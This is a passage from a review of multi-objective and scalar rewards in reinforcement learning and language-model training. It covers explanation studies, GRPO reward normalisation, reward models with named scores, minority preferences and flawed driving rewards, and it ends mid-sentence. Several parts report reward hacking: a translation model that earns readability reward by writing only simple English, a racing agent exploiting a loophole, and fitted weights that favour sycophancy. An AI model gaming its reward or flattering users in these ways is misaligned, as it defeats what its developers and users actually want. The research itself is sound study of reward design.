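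When the utility applies to each run (ESR), even a complete list of average values may not explain a choice. In Vamplew and Foale's toy problem, tossing a coin and choosing the opposite of the first payment both have average returns of (4, 4), so they do not differ on either objective, but the coin toss has a utility of 2 and the other option has a utility of 4. An explanation would have to mention that half the runs with the coin toss end at (8, 0) or (0, 8). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) shows when the agent expects each type of reward as well as how much, but it assumes that the types combine linearly, so it does not solve this problem.

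A decision made by a non-linear rule can still be easy to explain without working out how much each objective contributed. If the robot must keep the risk to the dog below 0.1%, the explanation for not swerving is that it would have raised the risk to 0.5%. This may be a stronger reason to keep the objectives separate than the original vase example, because a weighted total has no such limit.

### Do people understand the agent better?

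Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested separate values on 124 people at Oregon State University. None of them studied computer science or had taken a course on AI, but most had experience with strategy games. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of the objects on a map each turn. The agent had learned separate values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one.

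Participants saw 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. There were four groups:

- The control group saw the agent's action and the change in its score, with no explanation.
- The reward group also saw bars showing the separate values of every action.
- The saliency group instead saw maps highlighting the information that most affected the agent's predictions.
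- The last group saw both the bars and the maps.

At the end, every participant described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score and prefers to attack enemies. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

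The bars also helped some people find an error. The agent predicted large losses from hitting friendly objects even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

The results for predicting the agent's next action were much less favourable. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. At one decision, everyone in the reward group was wrong, apparently because they needed to know how much attention the agent gave to its own health. At three others, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people in the control group used simpler rules that happened to work,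 such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

The extra information also took time to use. Participants with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In the same experiment, people who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*).

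In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people about an agent's priorities instead of its next action. They ran two online studies, one with a simulated car on a highway and one with the game Pacman. After they removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 and 159 participants remained. Each participant saw several agents that had learned from different rewards. For each pair of objectives, such as driving fast and keeping to the right lane, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

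Each of the four groups saw either typical moments from the agent's behaviour or decisive ones, where its choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward. Each group saw these moments either as short videos or as still images with reward bars.

In both studies, participants who saw bars identified significantly more priorities correctly. Choosing decisive moments helped only in Pacman, and only without bars. The table shows two of the hardest comparisons, in which the agent's preference was slight. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give the right one a third of the time.

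| What participants saw | Car: speed or changing lanes | Pacman: ghosts or ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| Decisive moments, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Typical moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The bars raised accuracy above chance for the car, but in Pacman no group did better than chance on this question. Participants with bars did not feel noticeably more confident or satisfied than those who saw the videos of decisive moments, so people may be poor judges of which explanations help them.

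Someone who read only the reward function in Pacman would probably misjudge an agent's priorities. A power pill earned 5 points and an ordinary pill only 1, but an agent with equal weights on all its objectives gave ordinary pills the highest priority because the maze contained so many of them.

Three features of the experiments weaken these results somewhat. The bars nearly display the answer to a question about priorities, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. In Pacman, the researchers judged each agent's preferences partly from the same separate values that the bars show. They also trained their agents with HRA, so the bars may not reflect what the agents would go on to do. They checked that a car trained this way earned about as much reward as an ordinary one, but this does not test whether the bars are accurate.

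Neither experiment compares separate values with a single combined value. The participants without bars saw no values at all, so some of the benefit might come from seeing any estimate of what the agent expects. A direct test would show one group the total for each action and another group the separate values, with the same agent and images. The experiments therefore give moderate support to the claim that separate values help people understand an agent's priorities, and little support to the claim that they help people predict its next move.

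### From an objective's value to the network's reasons

A bar that shows −7 for animal safety doesn't show why the network predicted −7. The robot may have detected the dog, or it may have mistaken a cushion for one. Similarly, when a reward model scores a language model's answers on several named qualities, the scores don't show why it gave them.

Anderson and colleagues used saliency maps to fill this gap. They changed one feature of the game at a time, such as an object's health, and measured how much each predicted value changed. But in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used such maps to explain agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by changing the situation. For the robot, this could mean removing the cushion and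 checking whether the predicted danger disappears.

The type of agent also affects how closely the separate values are tied to the decision. The agents that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained choose actions by the sum of these values. In methods such as PPO, one network chooses the action and another estimates the value, so an explanation based on the estimates can be plausible even when its reason had little influence on the choice.

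Other explanations don't need separate rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain an action by the states the agent expects to reach and 10 that explain it by the expected rewards. If a robot trained on a single reward has a model that can predict collisions, it could show its owner a predicted collision with the dog, which might be easier to understand than a bar chart.

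### Explaining a choice among many policies

An agent trained on one weighted sum can show how each objective contributed to its decisions, but not which other trade-offs were available. The owner can learn whether a slower robot could have spared both the vase and the dog only if someone has trained such a robot. Multi-objective methods often produce a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the owner then needs help choosing one.

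Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) say in *TREX* that there is little existing work on this problem. Tamura and Arai (2024) measure the mismatch between a user's preferences and the available policies. Osika and colleagues (2024) group policies by both their returns and their behaviour in important situations.

Behaviour matters because two policies can reach similar values in very different ways. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Deep Sea Treasure that has treasures on both sides of the submarine. Neighbouring policies on the Pareto front can offer nearly the same treasure and travel time while heading in opposite directions. If hostile waters lie to the left, someone who looks only at those values will not notice the danger.

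Their method searches for such pairs automatically:

1. Record 50 runs of each policy.
2. Use a neural network to compress the states and actions of each run into three numbers, so that similar runs receive similar numbers, and average these for each policy.
3. Compare each policy's nearest neighbours in value with its nearest neighbours in behaviour.

Two scores, trustworthiness and continuity, summarise the comparison. Trustworthiness falls when policies that behave similarly have very different values, and continuity falls when policies with similar values behave very differently. Both scores are 1 when each policy's nearest neighbours in behaviour are also its nearest neighbours in value.

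| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasures along a smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, 80 policies | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper, 160 policies | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the two robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, policies with similar values therefore usually behaved alike, though a high average can hide exceptions. In one pair of neighbouring Hopper policies, the first lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the second stayed upright and moved smoothly. The HalfCheetah pair that stood out most looked almost the same on video.

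The robot policies came from a single training run for each task, and the researchers judged the videos themselves. They say their method cannot determine whether a difference matters to the user. If the designer forgot an objective, it is missing from both the value vector and the total, and the method can at most prompt someone to look. Mone and colleagues suggest using the method for scalar rewards too, to find where a small change in the weights greatly changes behaviour.

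Rajapakse and colleagues try to explain which behaviours produce a given trade-off. They divide an agent's runs into segments of 20 steps, group similar segments, and train imitations of the agent, leaving out one group each time. The robot in HalfCheetah has two objectives, speed and saving energy. With equal weights, leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for saving energy by 15%. Leaving out a group of longer strides had the opposite effect. An owner could learn from this that the robot saves energy by taking short hops.

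With three quarters of the weight on speed, however, leaving out any one group made little difference. The explanations also describe the imitations, which copy the original agent imperfectly. With equal weights, even the imitation trained on all the segments had a return for speed 10% below the original agent's. Each group requires another round of training. Rajapakse and colleagues did not test whether the results help anyone choose a policy.

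## Language models trained on one reward or on several

A designer can often compute the reward for a game or a robot with a short program. No such program can measure how good a piece of advice is, so developers of language models train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model takes a question x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y).

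Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the scores determine how often they choose each answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

An answer with a lead of 1 point should win 73% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 2 points should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model π then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

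$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In language model training, a run is a single answer and the reward usually arrives once, at the end, so the designer doesn't need the running totals discussed earlier. For example, the designer can use the smaller of a helpfulness score and a safety score as an ordinary scalar reward. For language models, the claim about lost solutions is therefore mainly about the information lost when developers combine the scores.

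### What happens when the total is normalised

A popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward R_j gets the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and answers with positive advantages become more likely. Developers with several rewards usually add them up first and then apply this formula to the total.

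Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, for a correct result and a correct format. In a group of two answers with totals 0 and t, the mean is t/2 and the standard deviation is t/√2, so the advantages are

$$\mp\frac{t/2}{t/\sqrt{2}} = \mp 0.707$$

The t cancels. Totals of {0, 1} and {0, 2} therefore give identical training signals, although the better answer meets one criterion in the first group and both in the second. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. This gives ∓0.707 for {0, 1} and ∓1.414 for {0, 2}. (They then rescale all the advantages in the batch, which keeps the two cases distinct.)

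*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, contains a more general proof. If GRPO sums the rewards before normalising them, it treats all reward vectors with the same weighted sum identically. Normalising each reward separately can preserve the differences between them.

But separate normalisation is still a weighted sum within each group, with each reward weighted by 1 divided by its standard deviation. These weights change from question to question. If half the answers meet a yes-or-no criterion, their advantage from that reward is 2 points higher than that of the answers that miss it. If only one answer in eight meets it, or all but one do, the difference is about 3 points. The larger weight can help the model learn from rare successes, but it can also magnify small differences that are only noise.

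Normalising each reward separately doesn't always restore the lost information. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. All three totals are 1, so ordinary GRPO gives every answer zero advantage and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues say separate normalisation gives non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two contributions cancel exactly. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer in the group.

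Another way to separate {0, 1} from {0, 2} is to keep the summed reward but stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where a small model learns to call software tools. The model trained this way reached 29.3% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for ordinary GRPO and 32.8% for their own method, and it never learned the required format.

### Does normalising each reward separately help?

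Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into Japanese using the sum of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, so they dominated the total. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote only simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The researchers proposed normalising each reward separately, some months before Liu and colleagues did.

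They also prove how strongly each reward influences the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98 if the rewards are summed before normalisation. If each reward is normalised separately before summing, both correlations are 0.71. The model that had stopped writing Japanese did much better with separate normalisation. Another language model rated its translations above those of the untrained version 69% of the time, compared with 36% when the rewards were summed first.

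However, the cause was a difference in scale, which an engineer could have corrected with fixed weights. The experiment compared separate normalisation only with sums of the rewards at their original scales.

Liu and colleagues report smaller gains. In their mathematics tests, models received one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows some of their results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

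| Test and measure | Before training | Sum first | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use, 1.5 billion: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion: too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7 billion: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, 7 billion: too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

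On AIME, neither method beat the original model's accuracy. Both mainly made the answers much shorter, and separate normalisation lost less accuracy. On easier mathematics tests, the two methods were often within a point of each other.

*Two is better than one* (2026) changes only whether the rewards are normalised before or after they are summed. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best accuracy was 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% when the rewards were summed first. After 280 training steps, the gap had grown, with accuracies of 67.2% and 46.5% respectively.

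Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found much less benefit. They used seven rewards to train models to write programs, including one for correct format (weight 0.05) and one for passing every test (weight 0.60). Their own method keeps the summed reward but divides it by a number based on how strongly the rewards correlate. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests, averaged over four benchmarks.

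| Model size | Sum first (GRPO) | Separate normalisation (GDPO) | Sum with new divisor (CorrGRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

Separate normalisation made almost no difference except in the largest model, and a summed reward did best at every size. The new divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so it changes only how much each question counts in training.

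The method with the best results also leaves the original problem in place, because it gives the same advantages to groups with totals of {0, 1} and {0, 2}. In the first group, only one reward varies, the divisor is 1 and the advantages are ∓0.5. In the second, both rewards vary together, the divisor is 2 and the advantages are again ∓0.5. This loss of information may matter less than getting the scale of the updates right.

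### Conditions and ordered checklists

In their mathematics tests, Liu and colleagues found that models trained with either method learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell at first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. This is the problem Hayes and colleagues described, in which an engineer has to guess what changing the weights will do.

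A better solution was to reward short answers only when they were correct:

| Answer | Plain sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

With this change, the sum-first method's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and its share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With separate normalisation, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect than before. The new rule is non-linear, so these results favour going beyond a plain sum of the two scores. But the rule still produces one number per answer, so a defender of scalar reward can accept it.

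*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a more elaborate rule for training a model to propose research ideas. A second language model checks each idea against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as good writing. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets, primary and secondary.

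The rule is meant to put the primary criteria first, but it can do the opposite. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets 7 points, while one that meets all five primary criteria gets 5. A plain weighted sum with 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would have worked better, because the four secondary criteria together could never outweigh a primary one.

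The trained model still improved. After one round of feedback and revision, it met the criterion for a sound method in 58% of cases, compared with 39% for the untrained model, and the criterion for handling risks in 35%, compared with 19%. It kept to the required length less often, in 18% of cases compared with 33%. The study doesn't compare the ordered rule with a simple count of criteria, and the two often coincide. The trained model's first drafts met on average only about one and a half of the five primary criteria, so most of them were probably scored by a simple count.

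Checklists may help for a different reason, by making answers easier to judge. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the researchers generated a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and used language models and small programs to check the answers. Training on the results raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks by a relative 5.4%, 6.9% and 6.4%, while other kinds of AI feedback had mixed effects. The researchers used the checklist results to rank the answers before training, so the model never learned from a vector of separate scores. The study is therefore better evidence for measuring qualities separately than for keeping them separate during learning.

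### Reward models with named scores

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) replaced one general reward model with twelve, each for a single principle such as factuality, empathy or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the comparisons used to train them. The twelve together predicted people's choices better than one general model. Paid raters preferred the language model trained on the twelve scores by a large margin.

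Williams also tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the product. The differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. This result fits poorly with the claim about lost solutions, because it suggests that the benefit came from measuring the principles separately and that a weighted sum of the scores was good enough. However, the test used a very small language model, and another language model judged the results.

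The named scores revealed a preference that a single score would have hidden. When Williams fitted the weights of the sum to human choices, the weight for avoiding sycophancy came out negative, which means that people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A developer who sees this can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new comparisons. Agreement with the original data then falls slightly, but the resulting model may be closer to what the developer wants.

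But a score doesn't necessarily measure what its name suggests. English text got almost full marks on the Japanese readability score because it contained no difficult Japanese words. Williams measured how accurately each small model reproduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements, but a model that copies them perfectly will also miss any false statement that GPT-3.5-Turbo misses. Readers may also trust a named score more than an unlabelled total.

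Some reward models also change the weights from one question to the next. Vamplew and colleagues mention ArmoRM, by Haoxiang Wang and others, which scores 19 qualities, including honesty, verbosity and safety, and weights them according to the context. A low safety score could then count heavily against an answer about medicines and hardly at all against a poem. An explanation of the total score would have to include the weights, and someone would still need to explain why the network produced them.

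Unlike the robot in the vase example, a language model trained with GRPO learns no separate values and has no record of which reward influenced an answer. Its developers can run the reward models on a finished answer, which is useful for monitoring, but even accurate scores explain only how the reward models rated the answer, not why the language model wrote it.

### One reward model for people who disagree

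If 80% of raters always prefer the longer answer and 20% always prefer the shorter one, the best fit for a single reward model is a probability of 0.8, which gives the longer answer a lead of about 1.4 points. The language model then learns to write long answers for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that this averaging happens in general. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the raters and chooses answers with probability p_u, a single reward model aims for

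$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

A reward model can score one answer above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. If every pair appears equally often in the data, Y wins 70% of its comparisons, X wins 60% and Z wins 20%. The reward model gives Y the highest score, although 60 raters prefer X to Y. Without Z in the data, X would score higher than Y.

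Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a single model trained on comparisons that mix different preferences ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. They suggest learning a distribution of scores for each answer rather than a single score, because a wide spread can reveal hidden disagreement.

Harsanyi's defence of adding up utilities therefore doesn't easily extend to a single reward model. If 60 raters slightly prefer an answer with a joke, 40 find the joke deeply offensive, and each rater always picks the answer they prefer, the comparisons favour the joke 60 to 40. A sum of utilities could easily favour the answer without the joke.

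Chakraborty and colleagues call their main theorem an impossibility result. It compares how well a group fares under the language model trained on the single reward with how well it would fare under a model trained only for that group. The gap is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)$$

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and λ, L and D are constants that describe the models. For the same ε, the lower bound is 4.5 times as large for a group with 10% of the raters as for one with 80%.

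The theorem shows less than its name suggests, because it concerns the gap between the trained model and each group's own ideal model. If two groups want opposite things, any single language model must disappoint at least one of them, however many rewards it was trained on. The theorem doesn't show that training one model on several rewards would reduce the gap.

Their alternative has two stages. The first finds the groups without knowing who belongs to which:

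1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.

The second stage trains the language model by maximin. Each step finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the model for that group.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews. The maximin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short, so training on a single reward missed a solution that would have suited both groups.

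The larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. As one group became rarer in the data, the single reward model predicted that group's choices less accurately. When the groups were equal in size, the model's accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When the majority had ten raters for every one in the minority, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

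Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. Each cell gives the result for the majority first and the minority second. (For equal numbers and for maximin, these are simply the same two groups.)

| Pair of groups | Single reward, ten to one | Single reward, equal numbers | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
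| 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, training on the single reward made the model worse for the minority than the original model in all three cases. Maximin left the minority 10 to 15 points better off and did not hurt the majority.

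However, the maximin reward models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of raters from each group, so it is fairer to compare them with the single reward model trained on equal numbers. The second group's gain is then only 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points if GPT-4 judged each question once. The experiment is good evidence that a single reward model overlooks a small minority, but weak evidence that maximin does better than balancing the data. Balancing does require developers to know who is in the minority, which the maximin method can infer.

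A single rater can have conflicting priorities, for instance when one option is faster and the other safer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters mark such options as incomparable. Developers usually discard these cases, which a single score can't represent. Learning several scores from them is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting some basic requirements has a convex training loss, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Large neural networks already have this problem, so the added difficulty may be modest in practice.

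### The cost of several rewards and who chooses the weights

The resources needed to train many reward models depend on the method. Williams used small add-ons to a shared network, which performed as well as twelve complete models and needed no extra graphics memory during the reinforcement learning stage. Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs a reward model for each group, and a group with few raters provides little data for its model.

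Serving many combinations of preferences with one trained model for each would cost far more. Vamplew and colleagues describe a cheaper proposal by Ramé and others, which trains one copy of a language model for each objective and averages the copies' internal parameters according to the user's weights. For a weighted sum of rewards, developers can also combine the copies' probabilities. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, explain that if π_i is the best model for objective i, the best model for weights α_i satisfies

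$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}$$

Suppose a safety model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a helpfulness model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Taking the geometric mean with equal weights and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives combined probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, without further training.

This formula fails for non-linear combinations, so Xiong and Singh turn a non-linear problem into a series of weighted sums, each with new weights that move the average rewards closer to a target. Their method also allows several groups to weight the same objectives differently. It can then train the language model either to satisfy every group's minimum requirements or to maximise a welfare function over the groups.

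Vamplew and colleagues propose something similar for pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values. Each person would have a utility function over shared objectives such as safety and creativity, and a generalised Gini function would combine the results. They know of no system that does this yet. Most multi-objective algorithms work efficiently with only two to four objectives, while one well-known theory of human values includes ten values. If every affected person counts as an objective, the number of objectives could be enormous.

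Most published training methods still add the rewards together. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, describe this as the usual approach, and their own method also ends in a sum. They report that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with rewards for correct results and for keeping to one language, and with a penalty for length. Each answer still gets a single advantage, even though several rewards contribute to it.

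In most of these studies, the researchers choose the weights themselves. Xiong and Singh suggest estimating them from how often people mention each objective, but people may not think to mention safety until something goes wrong. Fitting the weights to people's choices, as Williams did, can produce weights that favour flattery. The PRISM project, which Vamplew and colleagues describe, asked people directly how much qualities such as factuality and creativity matter to them, but its conversations are all in English and its participants are online workers. Vamplew and colleagues also consider letting the people affected choose the weights by consultation or a vote. This would be slow, and voting systems have known weaknesses.

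Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that weighting objectives is the wrong way to settle some conflicts between them. When objectives clash or essential facts are missing, they want the model to recognise this and ask a question, present several positions or refer the decision to someone accountable. They gave four current models 91 prompts of this kind, and only 13.7% of the answers handled the conflict or uncertainty properly. They partly blame scalar rewards, but didn't test models trained with vector rewards, which might fail just as often. A scalar reward could also favour asking the right question, as long as the raters value it.

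## How engineers design scalar rewards in practice

Developers of language models mostly learn rewards from people's ratings, but engineers who train vehicles and machines usually write the reward themselves. These engineers may not find a good scalar reward even where one exists. Studies of published rewards and of engineers at work give some idea of how often they miss one.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

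In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They included every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues devoted to driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

Researchers developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

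| Problem | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Ranking a bad trip above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that the trained agent exploits | One mild case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | No count |
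| Counting an outcome twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The first problem is shaping, which also caused trouble in Lunar Lander. For example, one reward penalized lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods are guaranteed not to change which policies are best, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

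To check how reward functions rank trips, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. One of the reward functions comes from the 2017 paper on CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress towards the goal and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for full collision damage, and 2 points each for moving completely onto the pavement and moving completely into the opposite lane.

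Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km trip at 60 km/h and a crash that causes full damage and leaves the car completely out of its lane.

| Trip | Distance | Speed | Damage | Leaving the lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crash halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crashing scores 501 points more than staying parked. Under this reward, wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

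Two of the nine rewards ranked these trips correctly but still tolerated a lot of crashes. One was for crossing an intersection, where a crash scores −10.1, waiting until time runs out scores −1 and crossing safely scores 0.8. If p is the probability of crossing safely, the car should go when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) > -1$$

which holds for any p above 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if one attempt in six or seven ends in a crash. The strictest of the nine rewards would accept a crash about every kilometre, which is 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply.)

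Knox and colleagues argue that a crash penalty can start small and rise to its proper level as the agent improves. A designer therefore need not keep the penalty small for fear that a large one would teach an unskilled agent never to move.

A scalar reward can rank the three trips correctly, so these errors don't come from using a single number. By the same calculation, a crash penalty of about 100 million points in the CARLA reward would make the car stay parked unless it could average 100,000 km between crashes. A penalty that large might make learning unstable, which would be a practical reason to treat crashes as a separate limit. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research projects, so their failure rates may not apply to the cars companies operate now.

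### Tuning rewards by trial and error

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two universities. Twenty-two had refined their most recent reward by trial and error. To evaluate a reward, 18 watched how the trained agent behaved. Only two scored example runs, the method Knox and colleagues used to find the crash problem without training an agent.

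Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should eat on as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The designer sets four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A reward of 1 for every step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise is correct and easy to write.

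The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. When they changed a setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again, the new ranking had little relation to the first. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement. With one reward, for example, agents ate on about 6 of the 200 steps when the discount factor was 0.99 and on about 47 when it was 0.8.

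Part of this is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal under the reward. The correlation of 0.11 between two learning rates is better evidence that a reward can suit one version of an algorithm and not another, because changing the learning rate doesn't change the optimal policy. Averaging over only ten runs also leaves some noise, which lowers the correlations.

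Booth and colleagues then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The correlations between the algorithms' results ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to 46 meals per run with a deep version of Q-learning and almost none with A2C. The researchers had picked this reward for its large gap, and in 30 further runs the gap was smaller, with about 28 meals for deep Q-learning and 3 for A2C.

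The 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from the simple correct reward, but 97% of participants added other incentives.

Of the 30 final rewards, 25 made the right behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had misstated the task in at least one layout, although they had only four numbers to set.

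One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This looks sensible, but an agent that maximises the total stays at the water and never eats. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent can eat for five steps before it becomes thirsty and has to walk back. The two options then earn

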